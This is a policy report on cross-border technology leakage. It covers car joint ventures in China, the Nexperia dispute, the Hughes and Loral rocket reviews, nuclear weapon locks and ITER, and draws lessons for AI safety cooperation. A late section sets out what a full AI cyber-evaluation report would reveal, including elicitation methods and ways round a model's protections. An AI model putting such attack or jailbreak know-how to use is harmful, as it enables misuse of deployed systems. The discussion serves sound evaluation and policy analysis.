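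The resemblance took a long time to appear. It was strongest in partnerships more than ten years old, and there was no sign of it in those younger than five. Snecma's experience with the CFM engine suggests something similar, since the company had not learned to build an equally good core after a decade of working beside GE's.

### Workers, suppliers and missing patents

Formal patent transfers explain almost none of the learning. Chinese authorities recorded 10,626 patent transfers or licences involving the car industry between 2001 and 2019, and only 27 came from a joint venture.

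Workers changing jobs explain more of the leakage. Bai and colleagues used the LinkedIn profiles of 52,898 people who had worked in the industry to count moves between firms. Of those who left a joint venture for a Chinese car maker, 27.2 per cent went to the venture's own Chinese parent, about three times the share expected by chance. They estimate that these moves account for 34 per cent of the leakage to partners.

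Shared suppliers account for another 14 per cent. On average, a joint-venture model shared 12 parts suppliers with one of its partner's own models, compared with 5.4 for a pair of models from unconnected firms. A supplier that has learned to meet Volkswagen's standards can sell parts of the same quality to Volkswagen's partner.

About half of the leakage remains unexplained, and the two estimates are only suggestive, because people may move to firms that are already improving and LinkedIn covers only some of the workforce. Both channels are legal and ordinary. A confidentiality clause can forbid engineers to take drawings, but engineers who change firms still know how to tune an engine.

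### Joint ventures in other industries

The car industry might be unusual, so a study of manufacturing as a whole is a useful check. Jiang, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, matched an official list of all international joint ventures in China to company accounts and patent applications from 1998 to 2007.

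Foreign investors tend to choose partners that are already large, productive and inventive, so these partners would differ from other firms even if the ventures had no effect. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared how much each partner changed after its venture began with how much firms without a venture changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ventures. The researchers found no systematic difference between the groups' trends in the seven years before a venture.

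After forming a venture, Chinese partners became about 7.3 per cent more productive than the comparison firms and applied for about 5 per cent more patents. The estimated productivity gain was 15 per cent under a second method, which allows the effect to vary between firms and over time. The gain was about 13 per cent when the foreign investor was American, roughly double the gain from other ventures. It was larger still with British investors, although that estimate has a wide margin of error.

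Other Chinese firms in the same industries also gained. The researchers calculate that this wider effect explains about 5 per cent of the rise in average productivity over the period. This effect grew after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and dropped the joint-venture requirement for many activities, even though joint ventures' share of foreign investment fell from more than 60 per cent in 1997 to about 20 per cent in 2012.

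Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign firms brought better technology once they trusted China's commitments and had more legal protection. If so, a partner who feels secure shares more technology and so leaks more of it. The evidence is indirect, because the improvement was not concentrated in the industries where China relaxed its rules most.

### Who pays for the transfer

Foreign firms accepted these terms, so they presumably expected to profit. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) tried to estimate what the policy cost whole countries. They started from the surprisingly small amount of investment between China and the United States, Japan and Europe. Their model of the world economy treats a company's know-how as capital that it can use in many countries at once. A firm that enters China must hand over part of this capital, which deters some investment.

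With this feature, the model matched actual investment flows much better. It implied large gains for China and losses for the countries investing there. Prescott (2015) adds a long-term cost in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, because firms that expect to give technology away have less reason to develop it. The model's better fit does not rule out other reasons for low investment, such as political risk.

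More recent work examines how joint ventures affected the foreign firms' competitors at home. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) reports that Chinese partners and other Chinese firms gained from American joint ventures, while American firms in the same industries did worse. In a related paper, Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimate that banning joint ventures from 1999 onward would have raised American welfare by 1.2 per cent. Large American companies benefited from the ventures, at the expense of smaller firms and workers' real wages.

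That estimate depends on the model, but the reasoning is sound. A company that shares technology receives the payment and bears only part of the loss, so it will share more than its country would choose. The gap between private and public interest would be wider for a dangerous capability, because the people harmed by misuse might have no connection with the company.

### Learning without using it

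Sabrina Howell was more critical of joint ventures in *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption* (2018), whose subtitle calls them an industrial policy that backfired. She studied how car makers responded to the fuel-economy standards that China introduced in 2009. Firms could meet the standards by acquiring better engine technology or by making smaller, less powerful cars. Foreign firms changed little. Chinese firms cut the power and price of their models by roughly an eighth relative to foreign models, and Chinese firms with foreign partners did worse than those without.

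Her explanation is about incentives. A Chinese parent company earns half the profits of its joint venture, and a good car under its own brand might take customers from the venture. The parent can make good profits from its partner's technology without developing its own.

Howell's result is compatible with the finding that partners learned. Bai and colleagues measured which things a car was relatively good at, after removing its overall quality from the comparison. If a comfortable partner put less effort into all its own cars, every score would fall together and their method would not detect it. Leakage could therefore have shaped the partners' cars while weak incentives lowered their overall quality. The timing also fits this explanation, since the Shanghai company SAIC and FAW launched the own brands in the study only in 2006, two years after the government had made home-grown brands an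 explicit goal.

State ownership also helps explain the difference between cars and other industries. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the productivity gain from a joint venture shrinks as the state's share of the Chinese partner rises, and disappears at about 42 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, but all the Chinese partners in the car study were state-owned. The firms that gained most from joint ventures were small, young and private, and probably had the strongest reasons to use what they learned.

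Government policy can supply the missing incentive to master foreign technology. Chen and Tang's *When China's Industrial Policy Works* contrasts high-speed rail, where China made good use of imported technology, with conventional cars, where it made much less use of it. China's railway ministry was in effect the only customer for fast trains, so it could insist that Chinese factories master the foreign designs. Car buyers had no such aim and could choose a Volkswagen.

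A partner may therefore hold know-how for years before it has a reason to use it, and its motives can change quickly.

### The American findings and China's answer

In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. It found that Chinese officials used ownership limits and administrative approvals to press American firms into transferring technology, and that China's licensing rules prevented those firms from negotiating market terms. It also found that the Chinese state directed purchases of American companies to obtain their technology and supported the hacking of American business networks. The Trump administration then imposed tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese imports.

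China denied forcing foreign firms to transfer technology, saying that no Chinese law required it and that the firms had signed their contracts voluntarily because they expected to profit. It imposed retaliatory tariffs on American goods and challenged the American tariffs at the WTO, where a panel ruled in its favour in September 2020. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeal body had lost its quorum the year before because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the ruling never took effect.

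Both sides had a point about the contracts. Foreign firms signed willingly, but the government had barred them from entering the market alone, which weakened their bargaining position.

### Two WTO cases without a ruling

The United States also filed a complaint, DS542, on 23 March 2018. It was much narrower than the Section 301 findings and challenged only China's written rules on licensing. One rule let a Chinese joint venture keep using foreign technology after the licence had expired. Others made the foreign licensor liable if the technology infringed someone else's rights, and gave any improvement to whichever side had made it. The European Union filed a similar case, DS549, that June, and later widened it to cover the approval of foreign investment in electric cars and crop seeds.

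In March 2019 China repealed the main licensing rules in dispute. That June, during trade talks with China, the United States asked the panel hearing DS542 to suspend its work. A panel loses its authority if its work is suspended for more than twelve months, and this one lapsed in 2021. The European case never went beyond consultations. The complaints probably helped change the written rules, but the WTO has never ruled on whether China forces foreign firms to transfer technology.

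China's Foreign Investment Law came into force on 1 January 2020. Article 22 requires technology cooperation to be voluntary and forbids officials to use administrative means to force a transfer. Two weeks later, in the "Phase One" trade agreement with the United States, China promised not to require or pressure American firms to transfer technology. The agreement has no neutral judge, so if talks about a suspected breach fail, the complaining side decides whether to retaliate.

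### Why a written ban is hard to enforce

WTO rules already prohibited China from explicitly demanding technology as a condition of market access. Bai and colleagues note that the exchange of technology for market access therefore worked mostly through ownership limits. The government can require a foreign car maker to have a Chinese partner without mentioning technology, and the partner can ask for the technology in private. Bai and colleagues cite a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China in which 21 per cent of 434 companies reported pressure to transfer technology. In aerospace, the share was 44 per cent.

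A survey can suggest that a practice is common, but a complainant in court must prove that a particular demand was made. Officials may make such demands orally or only hint that an approval will take a long time. The company has most of the evidence but good reason to keep quiet, because it still needs approvals from the same officials. Once it has signed, the contract is evidence that it consented. These difficulties probably explain why the American case at the WTO was confined to published rules.

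The Foreign Investment Law is also weak as a model for a binding safety obligation because only Chinese officials and courts can enforce its limits on Chinese officials. The foreign firm's own government can do little except impose tariffs.

Even perfect enforcement would miss most of the leakage that economists have measured, because the bans cover coercion and not, for example, engineers changing jobs. Jiang and colleagues point out that knowledge also spreads when a venture's employees talk to people from other firms at restaurants and conferences, which a foreign government could not challenge at the WTO as a violation of intellectual property rights.

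China dropped its ownership limit for car makers in 2022, after Chinese firms had already gained much of the benefit from it. Bai and colleagues expect the concession to do these firms little harm, since most of the quality gap had closed by 2014.

### Nexperia: control in two countries

Technology can also move through the purchase of a whole company. Nexperia, a Dutch firm based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which car makers use in large numbers. A group of Chinese investors bought the business from the Dutch chip maker NXP in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech took control of it in 2019. Nexperia makes many of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Europe, but it sent most of its chips to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting, packaging and testing.

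On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe. No minister had used the law in this way before. He said Nexperia's management had serious shortcomings and Europe risked losing crucial technological knowledge. He later accused the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property abroad. Wingtech denied wrongdoing.

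Within days, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management, as Nexperia's European managers had requested. According to court papers, US officials had told the Dutch that June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave for Nexperia to avoid American export restrictions on Wingtech.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports of finished chips from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Car makers warned of shortages, and some cut production. The Dutch parent then stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, citing its Chinese unit's refusal to follow instructions or pay. In November China exempted chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill, but the court's measures stayed in force.

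The Dutch state could remove Zhang as chief executive and freeze a shareholder's votes almost overnight, but its authority was limited to the Netherlands. Although China could not reinstate him, it could block exports of the chips from its own territory. According to the head of the Chinese unit, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), about 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments had come from the Dongguan plant.

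The split also gave the Chinese unit a reason to do without its parent. It began looking for other sources of wafers in the last quarter of 2025. In August 2026 its top executive said that it had gone from losing its wafer supply to mass production on 12-inch wafers in less than 11 months (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, in the state-owned *China Daily*). The claim comes from an interested party at a product launch. If it is true, the attempt to keep the technology in Europe sped up the growth of an independent Chinese producer, although Wingtech might have built one anyway.

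Nexperia, the Dutch parent, now has trouble seeing what its Chinese operations are doing. It says it gave Wingtech and its auditor extensive information for Wingtech's 2025 accounts, but received no substantive response to its own requests for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026). Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

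The dispute was still open in November 2026. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). Days later Wingtech announced that the Amsterdam court had placed new restrictions on its dealings with Nexperia and its managers. Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 per cent since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

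The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a stake, possibly a majority. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) also reports that the officials deny any plan to divide the company, while Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations.

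## Rocket accident reviews, nuclear locks and other help with safety

Foreign car makers knowingly supplied technology to their Chinese partners. The American companies that launched satellites on Chinese rockets in the 1990s worked under licences that forbade them to improve the rockets, but they helped to improve them anyway because the rockets failed repeatedly and the companies needed to know why.

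### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The Reagan administration decided to let China launch American-made satellites, and in April 1990 the state-owned company China Great Wall launched its first foreign satellite. Its prices were low, but its Long March rockets were closely related to China's nuclear missiles. According to *China* (2003), a Congressional Research Service report, the CSS-4 intercontinental missile also served as the booster for three series of Long March rockets. Advice that made the rockets more reliable might also make the missile more reliable.

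Washington relied on two protections, one of which was the export licence. The State Department's 1991 licence for two satellites built by Hughes, a Californian company, required the company to get separate approval before giving any technical help that might improve a Chinese rocket or missile.

The other was a technology safeguards agreement, which protects a satellite while it is at a foreign launch site and is unrelated to nuclear safeguards. In a typical agreement, American staff control access to the satellite, and the host country promises to return any debris after a crash and not to examine the satellite. The United States and China signed one in December 1988 and another in February 1993. The United States has since signed similar agreements with New Zealand, Brazil and Britain, among others.

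In China, monitors from the US Defense Department controlled what technical information the company's engineers disclosed. The Air Force's handbook for monitors warned that a leak was most likely after a crash, because both sides would want explanations and ask technical questions. These arrangements protected the satellite much as black-box supply protects a centrifuge. They were less suited to protecting knowledge about the rocket, because the rocket belonged to China and the satellite makers wanted China to repair it.

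### A collapsing nose cone

Hughes lost satellites on Long March 2E rockets in December 1992 and January 1995. Both times its engineers blamed the fairing, the shell that covers the satellite on the way up. Hughes wanted China to correct the fault so that Hughes could launch and insure more satellites. It told Chinese engineers what was wrong, including flaws in how they had calculated the stresses of wind and buffeting.

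A monitor attended the meetings after the first crash. The company, Hughes, said the monitor had cleared each disclosure, but he doubted that he had, and the surviving records only partly support the company. Even if he had cleared them all, he had no power to expand what a State Department licence allowed.

By 1995 the Commerce Department had taken over some satellite licensing, while the State Department still controlled help with rockets. Hughes asked Commerce, where an official approved the disclosure without consulting the other departments because he assumed the fairing was part of the satellite. He later conceded that this was a mistake. No one had evaded the licensing system, but the information reached China without the legally required approval.

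### The committee that asked questions

On 15 February 1996 a Long March 3B tipped over before it had cleared the launch tower and crashed 22 seconds into its flight, destroying a nearby village. Chinese reports put the death toll at six, while other estimates ran to about 100. The rocket was carrying a satellite that the American company Loral had built for Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. There was a safeguards agreement, but Chinese officials controlled the site and kept the American team away from the wreckage for about 12 hours. Loral later found that the satellite's encryption devices were missing from the debris it had shipped home. Some people suspected that the officials had used the delay to search for the devices, while others thought they had used it to remove bodies or make the site safe.

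Insurers had paid almost $500 million for earlier Chinese failures and would not cover further launches until outsiders had reviewed the Chinese investigation. China Great Wall invited Wah Lim, a senior vice-president at Loral, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German firm Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with several retired experts. The group met in California in late April and then in Beijing.

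The Chinese investigators had traced the crash to the unit that measures the rocket's orientation, where they believed a wire in the inner frame had repeatedly broken contact and reconnected. But their simulation reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight, and readings from another part, the follow-up frame, had stayed flat throughout. The investigators treated those readings as bad data. The reviewers asked them to explain the readings, suggested that a single break without reconnection was more plausible, and recommended testing other possible locations for the fault.

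Ten days after receiving the committee's report, the Chinese began examining the follow-up frame. Within about a month they found the fault there, and they later traced it to failed joints in an amplifier. The Defense Department concluded that the review had very likely led them to the true cause.

As far as the record shows, the reviewers gave away no American designs. They contributed questions, which they knew to ask because they had investigated similar failures before. Loral had told them in an export briefing that, without a licence, they could ask questions, accept or reject the Chinese conclusions, and discuss anything in the public domain. American law is stricter, because helping a foreigner with a rocket counts as a "defense service" even if all the information is public. An experienced engineer may therefore need a licence to share an encyclopaedia article during a technical discussion,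 although simply giving someone the article requires none.

Loral had a security committee for preventing such mistakes. The company, 49 per cent of which had been owned by foreign investors, had set it up with the Defense Department in 1991 to protect controlled technology. On 11 April 1996 an outside member urged the company to send any report to the State Department first. Everyone present agreed, but nobody told Lim. Loral faxed China a draft on 7 May and the final version on 10 May, the day its general counsel believed she had stopped it. A Defense Department analyst learned of the report from a trade newspaper.

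### How much the reviews helped China

American agencies disagreed about how much damage the Loral report had done. In June 1996 the CIA found that it had disclosed no significant missile technology. Two months later the Defense Department said it could moderately harm national security. In 1997 the department's technology security office concluded that the help was likely to make both rockets and missiles more reliable. In a 1998 review, several agencies were most concerned about the Western method of diagnosing a failure, which China could apply to other weapons. They thought China was unlikely to choose the guidance system itself for future intercontinental missiles.

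These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the CIA considered only whether the report would help China's missile programme, while the other agencies also considered rockets and working methods. The advice on fairings had even less obvious military use, since China's deployed missiles had no fairings.

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate. In its report, published in declassified form in May 1999, the committee concluded that Hughes and Loral had both improved Chinese rockets and that Chinese missiles might benefit. It judged that the Long March 3B's guidance system could be adapted for a new mobile missile, but acknowledged that China would have to make it more rugged and would probably prefer a better system if it had one.

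Loral denied conveying any significant technology and said that the Chinese alone had found the cause, a defective solder joint. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the timing of the tests, because China changed its view of where the fault was after reading the report. But the Chinese had the flight data and might have found the fault without help, perhaps after another crash. CRS counted 28 successful Chinese launches in a row from October 1996 and asked whether American help had contributed. The run is weak evidence that it had, because China also made 44 corrections to the rocket in the same period, many of them to its own manufacturing.

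The Cox Report's claims about spying at American nuclear laboratories met much stronger criticism. The committee broadened its inquiry to cover that subject in October 1998, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Scholars have found many of the claims inconsistent with the evidence. The best-known suspect, Wen Ho Lee of Los Alamos, spent nine months in detention before prosecutors dropped all but one of 59 charges. The evidence in the launch cases is stronger, because investigators had the faxes, the minutes and the companies' own admissions. In those cases, only the inference that better rockets meant better missiles is doubtful.

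The Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation, but the cases ended in civil settlements. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003. Congress had returned all satellite licensing to the State Department, effective March 1999, which closed the gap between departments that Hughes had used. Sanctions stopped all satellite exports to China from September 2001. In 2013 Congress allowed looser rules for most other countries but kept the ban on China.

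### Locks for other countries' nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. Nuclear powers have reason to want their rivals to have these locks, since a weapon that is stolen or used without authorisation could start a war that neither side wants. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The strategist Thomas Schelling remarked that once someone had the idea, a 12-year-old could understand the mechanics in minutes.

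The political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses such cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) to explain when states can share safety technology. A state can share a simple device by describing it, without mentioning its own weapons. Later locks are built into the warhead's firing system, so advice about them has to cover how the warhead works. Much of that advice is know-how that has to be passed on through close contact, which may reveal each side's designs. Scientists who already know each other can help with fewer explicit instructions.

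The American record fits this argument in part.

| Recipient | What Washington shared | How | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Basic lock designs | Description | Yes |
| France, from the early 1970s | Advice on warheads, including safety | Comments on French plans | Mostly |
| China, 1990s | Storage security, but no locks | Workshops and a model facility | Partly |
| Russia, 1994–2005 | Monitoring systems connected to warheads | Long contact between laboratories | Yes |
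| Pakistan, after 2001 | Equipment and training for guards, but no locks | Supply and training | Partly |

China is the hardest case for Ding to explain. In the early 1990s, Chinese scientists asked for help with an older type of lock, probably one that American weapons no longer used. On Ding's account, Washington should have been able to share this lock. Washington refused, partly because officials did not know how to discuss locks without revealing something about current weapons, and the two countries' scientists had little shared experience. One American scientist recalled that Chinese colleagues had confused the locks with a different safety technique. The refusal also came soon after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, when any nuclear help to China would have been politically damaging. Politics can therefore prevent sharing even when a technology is simple enough to need less contact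 between scientists.

The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal but had withheld nuclear locks, partly because officials thought that sharing them would breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a secret means of disabling their weapons. A recipient therefore has to trust the device as well as the country providing it, unless the device is simple enough for the recipient to build itself.

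The law barred American experts from giving weapon designs to France, which had no equivalent of the 1958 agreement with Britain. They instead used a method that became known as negative guidance, listening to French plans and indicating which were on the wrong track, as the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989. American scientists later helped their Russian colleagues in a similar way, warning them off approaches that did not work without describing American ones. This method protects the helper's designs but can still pass on a great deal, since a scientist who knows which approaches fail can skip years of experiments. The Loral committee did much the same for the Long March rocket.

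Some nuclear cooperation avoided weapon designs almost completely. Between 1994 and 1998, American and Chinese laboratories held workshops on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and built a model storage facility in Beijing. Steering groups on both sides approved the topics beforehand, and the Americans rehearsed how to handle sensitive questions. One Chinese institute refused a joint experiment on detecting nuclear tests because the data might have revealed the size of China's past explosions. The programme was making nuclear material harder to steal and seems to have leaked nothing important. But the Cox Report alleged, on dubious grounds, that it had helped Chinese spies, and both governments let it lapse as a result.

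### Rating AI safety research by what it leaks

Bucknall and colleagues apply a similar test to four areas of technical work on AI. They ask whether cooperation between rivals could expose secrets, introduce hidden backdoors, advance dangerous capabilities everywhere or help one rival to catch up.

Protocols, such as agreed safety procedures and definitions of an AI incident, carry little risk because they mostly record what all sides already know, though the drafting can still favour one country's companies. Verification, or checking claims about a system, also carries fairly little risk. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used need not improve anyone's model. But inspectors in a data centre may notice its security arrangements, and research on verification hardware may require close knowledge of a rival's chips. A partner might also plant a flaw in the verification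 tools that lets it fake compliance later. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would reduce that danger.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Software for running tests reveals little, but a joint computing centre could train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are the most awkward area because testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they use can also work outside the test. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some of their products.

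The ratings come from reasoning about each area, not from measuring how much information past cooperation leaked. The areas are also so broad that the details of a joint project matter more than the area it belongs to. For example, a protocol for protecting model weights falls in the area rated safest, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that work on it could expose weaknesses in existing security.

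Lara Thurnherr, one of their co-authors, made a more detailed proposal in March 2025. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American government institutes that test AI models should tell their counterparts in an international network. For each kind of information, she asks whether it contains companies' secrets and whether a leak could advance capabilities or harm national security.

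Information that raises neither concern goes on a list called "No Brainers", for sharing by default. This list includes testing standards, testing software, definitions of incidents and lessons about running an institute. The "Gray Area" covers forecasts of capabilities, early research findings, detailed test methods and test results shared after a model's release. Officials would decide case by case whether to share these. The "High Trust" list contains test results from before a release, access to unreleased models, companies' reports of cyberattacks and proprietary information such as weights. The institutes would normally keep this from the network but might share some of it with a close ally.

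The division is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it holds back the information that other countries would most need in an emergency. A result shared after a model's release comes too late to help a government prepare for it. Thurnherr justifies the delay partly on the grounds that the institutes need to keep companies' trust, since companies with no legal duty to cooperate could stop giving them access. A law requiring access would weaken this reason for delay, though results could still leak to rivals. She expects the lists to need frequent revision for this and other reasons.

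### What a full test report would teach

Suppose an institute builds 20 practice networks to test whether a new model can break into company networks. With a plain instruction, the model breaks into 4. The testers then give it better tools, a file for notes and several attempts at each network, and it breaks into 13. A complete report to a partner institute would contain much more than those two numbers.

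| Part of the report | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|
| The 20 networks and the scoring rules | Train another model to pass the test, or measure progress towards the same capability |
| The tools, instructions and number of attempts | Get better results from a different model |
| Scores at each level of spending | Estimate what an attack would cost |
| Records of successful break-ins | Copy the attacks, or use them as training examples |
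| Points where the model got stuck | Choose what to improve next |
| Ways round the model's protections | Misuse the released model at once |

The second row is probably the most valuable to a rival developer. Nine of the 13 successes came from the testers' method, not from the model alone, and a reader could try that method on another model the same day without the tested model's weights. The last row is the most valuable to a criminal, who needs only access to the released model, not its weights.

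The institute could report only that the model broke into more than half of the networks, and warn the partner which kinds of system to repair. It could publish only a hash of the attack records, as Anthropic did with unrepaired software flaws. A rival could still learn from the shorter report that the capability is within reach, but would learn much less about how to achieve it.

A reassuring result is harder for a partner to check. If the testers had stopped after the plain instruction, they would have reported 4 successes out of 20, and the model would have looked much safer than it was. A partner who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model is weak or the test was poor. To judge the score, the partner needs to know what tools the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and where the model got stuck, which are some of the most sensitive parts of the report. The institute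 could instead invite the partner's staff to run their own test on its premises. The documents would then stay at the institute, but the visitors would leave with the know-how.

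## ITER and CERN

Advocates of a joint AI laboratory most often cite ITER and CERN as models, and both share far more than a cautious testing institute would. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

ITER and CERN can be open because their work is not very dangerous. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Hydrogen bombs do this in an instant, and in the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also kept their research on slower, controlled fusion secret. By 1958 they had declassified most of it and presented it that year at a United Nations conference in Geneva. A reactor like ITER confines hot gas in a magnetic field, which teaches little about building a bomb.

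### Votes and vetoes at ITER

The seven members signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in Paris on 21 November 2006, and the Official Journal of the European Union published it. The agreement puts the project under a Council of all the members, and the Council's voting rule depends on the subject.

| Decision | Rule | Who can block it alone |
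|---|---|---|
| Total budget, cost shares, director-general, new members, non-proliferation policy | Unanimity | Any member |
| Annual budget and programme | Consensus or, failing that, a weighted vote | Depends on the weights |
| Moving the supply of a component to another member | The same, plus the consent of the members concerned | Those members |
| Health, safety and licensing | The same, plus the EU's agreement | The EU |
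| Extending the agreement | Unanimity | Any member |

The voting weights reflect each member's contribution, but the agreement leaves the exact numbers and thresholds to the Council's rules. The EU pays 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members pay about 9.1 per cent each, according to ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). If votes matched these shares and a simple majority were enough, the EU could win a vote with the support of any one other member.

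The last row of the table may matter most. The agreement came into force in October 2007 for 35 years, with the last five reserved for shutting the reactor down. ITER now plans to start research in 2034 and to begin using its main fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, in 2039. The shutdown should already have begun by 2039, so the Council must vote for an extension by 2036, and any one member could block it.

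### Parts, patents and peaceful use

Members contribute mostly in kind. Each has an agency that orders components from its own industry, and the central organisation in France specifies, accepts and assembles them. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot gas, has nine sectors weighing 440 tonnes each. South Korea made four and Europe made five, the last of which reached the site in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

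Governments like this arrangement because their own companies learn to build the parts. But as with the CFM engine, parts from different factories have to fit together, in ITER's case to within a few millimetres for the sectors. The central organisation also cannot replace a poor supplier unless the member concerned agrees.

ITER's intellectual property rules favour sharing. A member that invents something while working on ITER must license it free of charge to the others for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them commercial fusion licences on terms as good as it gives anyone else. These licences last even if a member leaves, so a departing member can keep using what it has learned.

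A company's existing trade secrets have more protection. The company must let ITER use them to build, run and repair the reactor. If another member wants them for its own research, the company's government need only do its best to arrange either a paid licence or a sale of the finished part, which is a form of black-box supply.

Article 20 of the ITER agreement limits everything members receive or develop under the agreement to peaceful purposes and forbids passing any of it to a third party for weapons, but it provides no inspectors to check compliance. If members disagree about a breach, they can consult, ask the Council's chair to mediate or agree on another procedure, but nobody can compel them to accept a ruling. The article also lets a member withhold technology that its own export laws prevent it from sharing. Some risk remains because tritium can also make nuclear weapons more powerful,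 but handling a material is easier to control than sharing knowledge.

### The French regulator's hold

The duties that members owe each other are therefore weak, but the project's duty to its host country is much stronger. ITER has legal immunities like other international organisations, but Article 14 requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the environment and several related subjects. Under Article 12(4), its immunities do not reduce this duty. ITER is therefore legally the operator of a French nuclear installation, number 174 on the official list.

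In November 2013, France's nuclear regulator, ASN (ASNR since a 2025 merger), set a hold point that barred ITER from assembling its tokamak, the ring-shaped machine at the heart of the reactor, until the regulator agreed. ITER applied for that agreement on 1 February 2021. On 25 January 2022, ASN's president, Bernard Doroszczuk, replied that assembly could not begin.

Most objections in the letter from ASN (2022) were linked. Fusion produces neutrons, which gradually make the surrounding materials radioactive. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum its design had to allow for. Its maps of radiation levels did not properly account for the materials becoming radioactive, so ITER could not use them to prove that workers in nearby rooms would be safe. It also had not finished designing the shielding.

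Shielding is heavy, and the concrete slab under the machine had already come away from some of its earthquake bearings. ITER's structural model left out this damage, the weight of recent and future design changes, and the most extreme earthquake that the plant has to withstand. In 2014 ASN had let ITER pour the concrete under the tokamak on condition that it prove, before installing the equipment, that the slab could carry the load. ASN now insisted on that proof.

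The first two sectors of the vacuum vessel had also arrived with the wrong dimensions, and ASN wrote in the same letter that it was not satisfied that ITER could weld them together and check the welds reliably.

ASN told ITER to review the whole design, preferably with help from outsiders, and then to submit a new file containing the finished design and all the safety demonstrations. In the meantime, it urged ITER to avoid hard-to-reverse work on the faulty sectors.

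ITER's head of safety described the letter as part of a normal process and hoped to provide the main answers by mid-2022. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, treated the ban as applying to the welding of the first two sectors, which ITER considered irreversible. That May, ITER lowered its first complete module, a vessel sector with its magnets and heat shield, into the pit. The regulator seems to have accepted Perrier's reading, since its later reports mention modules in the pit without objection.

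In its report for 2022, ASN found that ITER had not supplied enough for a decision on the hold. In 2024 ITER proposed to prove the reactor safe in stages instead of for its whole life at once, using what it learns in each stage to justify the next. ASN thought this suited an experimental machine, but warned that ITER might make choices at one stage that left it unable to prove the next stage safe. According to ASNR's report on 2025, ITER planned to apply again in 2026 and still could not start assembling the vessel without permission.

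The regulator has also made concessions. In April 2026 it exempted the vessel from pressure-equipment rules because magnetic forces matter more to the design than cooling-water pressure, according to the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026). ASNR still supervises the vessel.

### What delayed the reactor

ITER planned to produce its first plasma, or hot gas, in December 2025 and to start using deuterium and tritium in 2035. Those dates have slipped to 2034 and 2039, and the regulator's hold probably accounts for little of the delay.

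In November 2021, two months before the letter, tests found leaks in a heat shield. Its cooling pipes had corroded because manufacturing left them under stress. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER's fresh delays* (2022) puts the length of such piping at about 23 kilometres. The sectors with the wrong dimensions were a second major fault. ITER had hoped to repair the installed sector in the pit, but its new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said the leaking pipes left no choice but to remove the module (World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*). ITER would have had to remove it even if ASN had approved the welding.

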